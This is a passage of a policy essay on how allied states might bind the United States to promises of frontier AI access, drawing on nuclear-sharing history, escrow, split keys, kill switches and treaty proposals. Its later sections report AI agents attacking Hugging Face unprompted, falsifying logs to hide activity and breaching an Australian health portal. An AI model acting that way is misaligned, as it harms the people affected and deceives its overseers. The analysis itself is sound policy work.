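The promises about collaboration after the war were weaker. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". When Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of this agreement, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy. Congress did not learn of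 the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

President Truman renewed the promise in November 1945, when he signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the disagreement that followed. Britain decided to build reactors to produce plutonium, and American officials hesitated to help put them in a country so exposed to attack. Truman told Prime Minister Attlee that the promised cooperation covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it included designs for plants. Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to the results. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where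 they benefited, but much less on matters where Britain would benefit.

Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive, 1946). Section 10 banned any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who disclosed secret atomic data to give a foreign country an advantage could go to prison for 20 years. Under section 8, an international agreement took precedence over the Act only if it was made after the Act and the Senate or Congress had approved it. The Quebec Agreement met neither condition.

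#### Uranium for information

Britain still had leverage because the two governments had agreed in July 1946 to split new uranium ore equally. Britain's stockpile grew to about 3,200 tons, far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. That shortage helped bring the United States back to negotiations in late 1947. The British negotiators arrived with instructions not to ship any of the stockpile.

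On 7 January 1948, Britain and the United States replaced the Quebec Agreement with an informal arrangement called a modus vivendi. Britain gave up its veto over the use of the bomb and most of its surplus uranium, and the United States received all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as each country's law allowed. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, Lovett (1948) told a congressional committee that the exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". He was trying to persuade sceptical members of Congress to accept the deal, but Arneson later confirmed that the 1946 Atomic Energy Act led the United States to share less than Britain wanted.

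The United States never openly renounced the Hyde Park promise. Truman interpreted the renewed promise narrowly, Congress passed a law that conflicted with it, and Britain agreed to new terms. Uranium ore had been Britain's best protection, since the United States needed more of it every year. Britain gave it up in return for exchanges of information that the United States could limit by law.

Attlee tried once more in December 1950, during the Korean War. According to Jessup's (1950) *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*, Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, it "wasn't made any better by writing it down". The next day, after his advisers reminded him how angry Congress had been about the old veto, he approved a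 communiqué that expressed only a desire to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their own.

#### The 1958 agreement

Congress first loosened the ban in October 1951 with *Public Law 235*, which let the government share some restricted data under conditions. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Congress amended the law again on 2 July 1958, and the United States and Britain signed a broad agreement the next day. Within a year, according to a history hosted by ICAAD, the United States concluded narrower agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey.

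*Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, begins with the statement that Britain and the United States had both made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain's progress made it a more useful partner and gave the United States less reason to keep secrets from it. Britain therefore regained American help partly by showing that it could develop weapons alone. This took 12 years and a weapons programme, and few of today's partners could make a comparable effort in AI.

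Under Article I of the 1958 agreement, each government shares only what it judges will promote its own security without unreasonable risk, which leaves it a great deal of discretion. Article V rules out transferring complete weapons. Neither government could end the whole agreement alone, but either could end the article on exchanging information with a year's notice, and only at the end of the first ten years or of a later five-year term.

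A separate article on materials and equipment had to be renewed every ten years, according to the Acronym Institute. In 2024 President Biden sent Congress an amendment that made every provision indefinite (White House, *House Document 118-156*, 2024). Cooperation has lasted 68 years, although Britain still depends on the United States to maintain its Trident missiles.

### Who controls NATO's shared nuclear weapons

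NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements divide the work among allies but leave the final decision with the American president. The United States holds the weapons. Outside experts estimate that it keeps 100 to 120 B61-12 bombs at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to *Nuclear deterrence in Europe and the French 'forward deterrence' initiative*, a European Parliament briefing (Clapp, 2026). Host countries provide aircraft and crews that could deliver some of these bombs. A mission would need approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every NATO member except France, and then authorisation from the American president.

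NATO (2026) describes American control and custody as "absolute", but also says that allies keep political control of all aspects of nuclear decision-making. Both statements can be true if political control means a share in deciding policy and a chance to object. A Belgian government could keep its own pilots on the ground, but it could not order them to use an American bomb or stop an American crew from taking off elsewhere.

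The equipment enforces this division. According to Army Recognition, the bombs are stored in vaults under the aircraft shelters, and American personnel guard and maintain them. Control was less secure in the early years. Thor missiles in Britain needed a British officer's key to launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead, but little prevented the British from seizing the American key. This account comes from doc.surf's *Nuclear sharing*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, so it may be unreliable. The United States later fitted its weapons with coded locks, which made them much less useful to anyone without the code.

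An American-run data centre in Germany could work similarly. The machines would be on German soil, but the model would be useless to the German government if only Americans could decrypt it. Hosting the data centre would also carry a risk. Clapp notes that allies with nuclear bases accept that the bases could become priority targets, and the data centre could become one too.

Europe's proposed alternative has the same structure. In March 2026, President Macron offered allies regular consultations, a part in French nuclear exercises and possibly temporary deployments of French nuclear-capable aircraft on their territory. But he refused to share decisions about using nuclear weapons and offered no formal guarantee.

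### Devices for holding the lead state to an AI bargain

Some of the methods below come from Forethought's proposals, and others are ordinary treaty practice applied to AI. They slow the lead state down, put something beyond its control, or leave it worse off if it breaks a promise.

#### Notice periods and appeal rights

A treaty could require the United States to give notice, perhaps 90 days, before it withdrew a model from a partner. This would prevent a sudden cut-off such as the June order and give partners time to move essential work to another model. If the treaty also let partners appeal to an independent panel, the United States would have to give reasons for a withdrawal, and the panel could order access restored.

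Washington could get around both with a security exception. A clause like Article I of the 1958 agreement, which lets each side judge its own risk, would leave very little of the promise. An American provider might also keep the old model running but withhold new ones, which could matter more to a partner's cyber defenders. Washington could also ignore the panel.

If the United States must give 90 days' notice before suspending an ally's access to a model, the delay could allow serious harm when, for example, someone discovers that the model can help attackers break into power grids. A treaty could let the United States suspend access immediately for a short fixed period and require it to justify any extension. Letting allies appeal a suspension carries its own risk, because the evidence may include the technique that defeats the model's safeguards, and each additional person who reads it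 could leak it.

#### Data centres on allied soil

A partner can close a site on its territory and stop the United States from physically seizing it. The essay on AI access in Forethought's newsletter suggests that partners build secure sites with American developers in return for guaranteed access. Sites abroad would also strengthen the developers' position against their own government.

The American operator would still have to obey American law, so Washington could order it to stop serving the host, delete the weights or withhold the decryption keys. Washington could also refuse licences for replacement chips. If the host took over the building, it might have working computers but no model to run on them.

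Each new site also gives thieves another target. The American objection to British reactors in 1946 would apply again to any site within easy reach of Russian or Chinese forces. The host itself might be tempted to copy the weights, particularly during a dispute over access.

#### Weights held by partners or in escrow

A partner could hold a usable copy of the model. Escrow is a milder version, in which a third party holds the weights and releases them to the partner if a specified event occurs, such as the lead state withdrawing access without notice. Either arrangement would protect the partner against losing the current model, provided the partner had the chips to run it.

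The lead state could weaken the promise by depositing an old version of the model in escrow or leaving out software needed to run it well. It could also pressure the escrow agent or deny that the conditions for release had been met. Neither safeguard would cover later models.

Theft is the most serious objection. Suppose that each storage site has a 2% chance of losing its copy each year and that these risks are independent. If nine countries each hold a full copy, the chance that at least one leaks is:

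1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

Those figures are only illustrative, and one careless site could raise the risk further. A partner would also need to keep guarding its copy if it left the alliance. NATO members accepted a similar duty in an agreement on atomic information, which they could end only by unanimous decision. Even after the agreement ended, they would have to keep protecting the information they had received (Overheid.nl, 1965).

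#### Keys split among several states

In Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted weights, if technically feasible, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to divide a key so that any six of nine shares reconstruct it and any five reveal nothing about it.

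Any six of the nine founders could unlock the model, even without American consent, whereas nothing could pass under the project's voting rules without the United States. To unlock the model itself, the United States would need five of the other founders. If each founder also had a copy of the encrypted file, partners would be protected from being cut off, and Washington could not take the model for itself. Theft would also be harder than if each founder held a full copy, because a thief would need six shares.

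However, a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Whoever controls the machine might then copy them from its memory, unless special hardware prevented this. The company that trained the model could also have kept an unencrypted copy. Four founders that lost or withheld their shares could lock everyone else out. In an emergency, such as a cyberattack that only the newest model could counter, the delay in gathering shares might be dangerous.

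#### Staged chip deliveries

Partners could deliver chips and chip-making equipment in batches, sending each one only if they still had the access they were promised. If they promised a million chips in ten equal batches and the United States broke the deal after the third, it would have 300,000 chips and would not receive the other 700,000. Britain's half of the uranium ore gave it similar leverage in 1947, because the United States needed each year's production.

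Delivering chips in batches fails to hold the United States to its promises once it no longer needs the remaining batches. If 600,000 chips were enough to give it a lasting lead, withholding the last four deliveries would not protect its partners. The United States could also stockpile chips or build more factories at home, and a visible plan to ration supplies would encourage both. Partner governments would need legal power to stop private companies that want to keep selling.

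Withholding chips adds no new way to steal a model, but it could start retaliation that leaves everybody with fewer chips and gives China more time. Taiwan would be in a particularly difficult position because it also needs American military support.

#### Means of disabling data centres

Forethought's project plan would give the leaders of the founding members kill switches to disable the computers, so the US government would gain much less by seizing the data centres.

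American engineers would have physical access to the sites, so they might disconnect a switch before anyone noticed. The government could also copy the weights to a secret site, or build one before breaking the agreement. Even if the switches at declared data centres worked perfectly, they would have no effect there.

The switches would be obvious targets for hackers and rival states, and a leader might use one because of a false alarm. Requiring several states to act together would reduce these risks but make the threat slower to carry out. Even without an attack, partners who suspected that the United States was about to disconnect their switches would have a reason to use them early. That could start a war if the switches destroyed data centres, though a one-day shutdown might lead to talks instead.

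### Forethought's "chips for frontier access" bargain

The essay in Forethought's newsletter combines several of these devices into one strategy for "middle powers", especially liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that American military and economic power will grow enormously as a result. Its author thinks that middle powers would struggle to catch up with American developers and should not try, but should instead use the fact that the United States needs them in its competition with China.

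In the basic exchange, middle powers keep supplying frontier chips and the United States keeps giving them frontier AI. The middle powers' companies should get the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces should get comparable access. To strengthen their position, the middle powers would host data centres, use American AI widely enough that its developers would lose a lot by cutting them off, invest in those developers and support American foreign policy.

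One argument is that access alone might keep these countries prosperous. Turning AI into goods requires factories, workers, expertise and established brands, many of which are outside the United States. If competition among developers kept prices low, much of the profit could go to the owners of these other inputs. That may happen, but only if developers don't take over those businesses themselves.

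If Washington refused access, middle powers would turn to China. Ultimately, they would have to threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States, which the author admits is well outside what politicians would now consider.

#### The proposed guarantee

The essay says that once the United States had superintelligence, it might not need its allies and could withdraw their access. It therefore argues that middle powers should demand kill switches on American data centres at a later stage, when governments understand what is at stake. The essay goes further than the project plan in suggesting that allies could destroy the data centres if Washington withdrew access. It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and mentions the related possibility of putting data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

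A second guarantee would come from the AI itself. Middle powers would demand that developers train superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else under this guarantee. An extended version would also require developers to train the system to keep giving other countries equal access to frontier AI.

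The essay includes a strong case against this guarantee. The promise would bind only if the United States could not retrain the system, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or destroy its computers. That would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI, which the author concedes might seem insane to Americans. Inspecting the training run would not be enough, because partners would also have to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the system. The author compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. More realistically, control would pass to such systems gradually, with no clear moment when the promise became binding.

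Partners lose leverage as the American lead grows, so one proposal is that they begin now with smaller demands. These include access to the rules that govern powerful AI in the American government and a requirement that military AI obey international law.

#### Objections to the bargain

The threat to supply China is currently hard to believe. Most of these countries rely on American military protection, and some fear China more than losing access to a model. They could also lose the trust on which their access depends by making the threat. The threat would be more credible if the United States had already abandoned them, but by then they might have less to offer.

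A destructive kill switch would also create a commitment problem for the partners, who could threaten to destroy American data centres over tariffs or military bases and could not prove that they never would. The United States would have good reason to refuse the switches while it was strong enough, and to remove them as soon as it could. If partners had adopted American AI as widely as the essay recommends, destroying the data centres would also shut down their own companies and ministries. They might carry out such a threat if they faced conquest, but they would be very unlikely to do so over a six-month delay in receiving a new model.

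The plan also needs the middle powers to act together. A reader commenting on the essay asks whether they would remain a bloc or each deal with Washington separately. Washington could offer Japan good terms if it ignored a British boycott, and each country would have a reason to accept such an offer before the others did.

The author, who lives in Britain and admits bias, lists further disadvantages of stronger middle powers. War and a race to build dangerous technology could become more likely, and the effort to alert governments might speed up AI development.

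Hosting, investment and gradual chip deliveries seem worth pursuing even if the plan as a whole fails, because partners can start them without first getting an American guarantee. The kill switch is much less promising, because the United States would have to accept it while it still needed its partners, who would then have to keep the switch working after they were no longer needed.

### Which promises survive a change of government

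A promise can bind the president who makes it but still be easy for a successor or Congress to undo. How easy it is depends on the promise's form and on whether Congress knew about it.

| Form of promise | Who can undo it on the American side | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken assurance | The president who gave it | Truman's promise to consult Attlee, 1950 |
| Non-binding declaration | Any administration | Pax Silica, 2025 |
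| Agreement made by the president alone | A later president, or Congress by passing a law | Quebec Agreement, 1943 |
| Agreement made under a statute and submitted to Congress | Congress by passing a law, or an administration using the agreement's own exceptions | US–UK agreement, 1958 |
| Treaty with the Senate's consent | In practice the president, by withdrawing, or Congress within American law | Defence treaty with Taiwan |
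| Weights already delivered | Nobody, as far as that model is concerned | None known for a leading American model |

Even the Senate's consent does not guarantee that a treaty will last. President Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan under its notice clause without asking the Senate. Congress can also override a treaty by passing a later statute. The United States would then be in breach of international law, but its partner would have few ways to enforce the treaty.

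A statute would probably protect partners' access to AI better than a president's promise. Congress could require notice and a hearing before an export order applied to named allies. A later Congress could repeal that law, but repeal would need the approval of both chambers and normally the president's signature, and partners would have advance warning.

The present arrangement does little to hold the United States to its promises. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that American officials are taking control of access to frontier AI with almost no legal basis, and he expects their decisions to be unpredictable for allies as well as companies. He wants Congress to pass limited legislation soon, because laws written during a crisis have often given the executive more power. The bill he favours, the FRONTIER Act, would bring in independent evaluators. That could make decisions less arbitrary, but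 allies would have no right to access unless a separate provision gave them one.

Congress can also break the promise, as Britain learned in 1946. Later nuclear agreements reduced this danger by involving Congress from the start. President Eisenhower had to submit the agreement he proposed with Italy in January 1961 to Congress before it could take effect, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held a public hearing on it. This took longer than a private understanding between two leaders, but members of Congress at least knew what the United States had promised.

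## Whether the structure makes frontier AI safer

Partner states might put up with weak American promises if final authority in Washington made frontier AI safer for everyone. Supporters of a single lead state expect this for three reasons:

1. Fewer developers would race each other, so they could spend more time on safety.
2. One authority could stop a dangerous release anywhere in the alliance.
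3. The alliance would be ahead of its rivals, and it could use its lead to proceed carefully and to bargain with them.

The reasons depend on one another. Stopping a release achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, and a lead over China makes nobody safer if American companies use it up by racing each other.

### Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, to give its owner an overwhelming military advantage, so he wanted the US government to take charge of building it with its closest allies. He argued that their project could give up part of its lead for safety research if it was well ahead of China's, but would have to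 rush if it was only just ahead. He compared the arrangement with the inner group of allies to the Quebec Agreement. That precedent is discouraging for the allies, because within five years Britain had lost its veto over American use of the atomic bomb.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a similar view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts both men's plans in the category "race ahead while slowing opponents". Amodei has since changed his position considerably.

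On 10 June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a detailed plan for regulation. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block models that posed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Abroad, democracies would form a coalition that shared chips and chip-making machines among its members and denied them to adversaries. Ideally, every country would eventually join. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

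Amodei's coalition would formally have no lead state, because each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". But the leading developers are American, so their training runs would be American affairs, and the other members would have no say in them without a further agreement.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s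 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejects a pause and wants talks with China to continue alongside export controls. He values the lead as much as he did in 2024, but now wants to use some of it to slow development.

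### How one decision-maker changes the errors

Suppose that five states each control a dangerous model, and that each state wrongly releases its model with a probability of 5%. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets out is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If a single lead state makes one decision for all five, the chance is 5%. Philosophers use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the problem that arises when any one of several actors can go ahead alone, so the least careful one decides for everybody.

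Giving each partner a veto has the opposite drawback. Suppose that a model is safe and useful, and that each of five states wrongly blocks it with a probability of 10%. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Wrongly blocking a model can be dangerous too, for example if hospitals needed it to find flaws in their software before attackers did.

Both calculations assume that the states judge independently, but partners may have little evidence besides the lead state's test results. Suppose that these tests miss a danger 4% of the time, and that all five states then approve the model. In the other 96% of cases, each state independently misses the danger about 1% of the time, so its total error rate is still about 5%. If all five must approve a release, a dangerous model gets through about 4% of the time, compared with about once in three million times if the states judged independently.

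Relying on the same tests also weakens the case for a single decision-maker. If each of the five states could release its model alone, the chance of at least one dangerous release would be:

0.04 + 0.96 × (1 − 0.9896⁵) ≈ 9%

The table also gives the matching figures for safe models. In the columns for shared tests, false alarms in the tests account for eight of the ten percentage points of wrongful blocking.

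| Who decides | Dangerous model released, independent judgements | Dangerous model released, shared tests | Safe model blocked, independent judgements | Safe model blocked, shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lead state | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Any of five states can release | 23% | 9% | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| All five states must agree | Under 0.01% | 4% | 41% | 18% |

The rates are invented, but other rates give the same pattern. When everyone reads the same test report, vetoes block many good models and hardly any bad ones. A partner that wants to make releases safer should therefore ask for its own access to the models before it asks for a vote.

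A single lead state is also safer only if it is about as careful as the states it replaces. With shared tests, a lead state that wrongly released 10% of dangerous models would do worse than five separate states with the error rates above. The lead state would also have to decide repeatedly. Over ten dangerous models, a 5% error rate would give it a 40% chance of releasing at least one.

The American alliance does not bind China, so the world would have at least two decision-makers even if every partner obeyed Washington. If each had a 5% error rate and judged independently, the chance of at least one dangerous release would be about 10%.

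### Whether fewer developers would race

American authority over partners has so far done little to ease the AI race, because the main competitors are American companies. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. Refusing chips to a developer in Brazil or Malaysia removes a competitor that was already well behind.

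Amodei admits that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic can make up for this by setting an example that others copy, partly because good researchers prefer to work for careful companies. The blogger thezvi answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own racing makes its rivals race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards would be far too low even if everyone adopted them. Authority over foreign access cannot settle this dispute, because a company can comply with every export rule and still train its next model as fast as possible.

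Merging the developers would reduce racing between them more directly. Belfield expects a joint project of the United States, its allies and companies to be less adversarial than several separate corporate or national projects. But in his staged plan, the remaining projects would join only late, and agreements with adversaries would come last, so for its first few years the joint project would still compete with other developers, although it would be comparatively careful.

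### How much time a lead buys

A lead over a rival buys a limited amount of time. Suppose that China is L months behind and keeps its pace, while the United States slows to a fraction s of its former speed. China draws level after:

L ÷ (1 − s) months

If the United States has a lead of 6.5 months and slows to half speed, China catches up after 13 months. At full speed, the United States would have reached the same capabilities in 6.5 months, so slowing down gains it 6.5 months. The gain equals the original lead however much the United States slows down, and slowing down more only makes China catch up sooner.

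ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the US lead over China at six to seven months, and Scher and colleagues gave a similar figure in 2025. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, so the lead would be too short to provide that time if China kept its pace.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese AI developers would slow down if American ones did, because they rely on American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, read published research and sometimes steal secrets. Without this help, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might not shrink. Limits on American computing power or automated research would reduce the American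 lead, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it.

These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that delaying releases protects the US lead without slowing what developers build and use internally. Limiting training slows that work but also reduces the lead. Washington has far more power over foreign access than over training, so at present it is better placed to protect its lead than to give up some of it for safety.

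The hub government must also be willing to give up some of its lead to slow development. In June, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing an army from the Second World War. A government that believes this has a strong reason to widen its lead. President Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto.

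#### How rivals might respond

China's response to Amodei was hostile. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. That reaction was predictable, since the plan would keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances unimportant.

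Supporters reply that a lead gives Washington something to bargain with. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. Such a threat might work, but it could also convince Beijing that it needs its own chips more urgently. The partners could also suffer, because China could retaliate against Dutch or Japanese suppliers for a threat that Washington had made without asking them.

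### The single authority's own mistakes

A government with the power to block dangerous models could also block safe ones, or use dangerous ones itself. Two days after Amodei asked for a government power to block releases, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions, the Commerce Department issued an order against his company, Anthropic, under a power that lacked those safeguards. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June order was a wrongful block.

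Lobbying can push the lead state towards too little oversight. According to Chatham House, officials had reportedly planned a 90-day review period for Executive Order 14409 before companies got it cut to 30 days.

The United States is also a major user of these models. Chatham House reports that a directive of 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. It adds that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The agency's director also decides which models are capable enough for review under the executive order. The agency's knowledge of hacking partly justifies this role, but it may be slow to see a danger in a tool it finds useful, and no partner has a right to question its judgement.

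Amodei shares part of this worry. He doubts it is safe to entrust such powerful AI entirely to governments or to companies, and wants each to check the other. He doesn't give the partners a similar role in checking the United States.

Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a closed coalition could not inspect outsiders to verify what they were doing, and that it would lack legitimacy. A biological weapon or an AI that escaped control would threaten countries outside the coalition as well as its members, but the outsiders would have no part in writing the rules. He would give a broader body, with the United Nations involved, the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems, and give the most exposed countries a central role in setting testing standards.

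Ryan is right that a coalition cannot verify what happens in countries that have not joined it. But his alternative, a body broad enough to include rivals, would either need many approvals, and so block many good releases, or let a majority overrule the United States, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. Including many countries in testing seems more achievable than including them in release decisions.

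### MIRI's agreement between two lead states

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. On that view, no lead is long enough to work out how. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China together halt development toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

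The treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would already cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴. Inspectors would also monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips can do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a hidden run on an unmonitored cluster would need at least this long to reach the ban:

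10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

The same cluster would pass the lower threshold in about a week, so the treaty would be much better at preventing large secret runs than small ones.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would match one that uses 27 times as much computation today. The treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence, a step they call regrettable but necessary. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

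#### The partners' place in the treaty

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the technical body that ran the inspections. The council could invite other countries to join a debate and give them sensitive information for it, or admit them as members later, but those countries could not demand participation or membership.

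For Britain or Japan, this would mean two lead states instead of one. They would gain no votes, but they would gain a limit on American AI training that Washington could not lift alone, which no American-led alliance offers. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, and the members could go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project that seemed to be heading for superintelligence. The draft suggests that Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

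With the error rates used earlier, two independent vetoes would let a dangerous change through only 0.25% of the time and wrongly block a safe one 19% of the time. MIRI would gladly accept that trade-off. But either power can also veto tighter rules. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it. If a breakthrough made 10²³ operations dangerous and China disagreed, the old limit would return after 30 days.

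#### Rivals as allies

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) addresses doubts about whether rivals would cooperate by comparing the agreement to wartime coalitions. In these, enemies set their quarrels aside to face a greater threat, as Athens and Sparta did against Persia, and the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did against Germany.

The comparison shows that such coalitions are possible, but the members of those coalitions could see an enemy army, while governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is coming soon and whether it would be deadly. MIRI accepts that the threat isn't yet clear, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat that created them. Scher and colleagues also concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They acknowledge, too, that the political will for it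 did not exist.

MIRI's plan covers both the United States and China, the two states whose race matters most, which an American-led alliance cannot do by itself. But an alliance is much easier to start. An alliance could come first and a plan like MIRI's could follow, as Belfield proposes, but only if the alliance's chip controls had not already persuaded China that every safety proposal is a way to hold it back.

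### The US–China dialogue

That suspicion has shaped talks between the two governments from early on. They first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a meeting in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese government sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, the two governments agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's first Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of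 2026.

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

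The governments left most of the details open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House did not specify a starting date for the channel, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

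Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover events such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow.

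The dialogue gives neither side any power over the other's models. It might still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. The announcements give the partners no part in the dialogue or the channel. If an American AI agent harmed a third country, the two powers could discuss it before that country heard about it.

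### What British testing has achieved

Britain has come closest to checking the lead state's models independently. Its AI Security Institute has had access to Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The joint British and American evaluation showed that the strongest American models could usually complete a simulated attack on a company network with their safeguards off.

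A government can use findings like these to judge how urgently to repair its networks, and a developer may change its safeguards because of them. But the institute cannot order an American company to delay a model. British testers had already examined Fable 5 when Amazon's researchers reported a way past its safeguards. Washington alone decided to act on that report, and the model was suspended.

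The institute's access also seems insecure. The *Telegraph* reported an American attempt to restrict it, and Anthropic reportedly skipped the institute's tests before releasing Mythos 5.1. Chatham House had warned in July that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis.

In the decision-error model, a partner can help most by testing independently. If British tests caught half of the dangers that American tests missed, the 4% chance of a shared mistake would fall to 2%, as long as someone with the power to stop the model acted on the results. A lead state that excludes its partners' testers gives up this protection for both itself and its partners.

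### The Australian Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia, an American treaty ally. The breach involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and Australia didn't learn of it until September.

A vote on releases would not have brought the warning any sooner, and a veto might not have prevented the breach, because agents can do damage while a developer is still testing them. According to VOA, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. A partner that can only approve finished models has no protection against damage done during testing.

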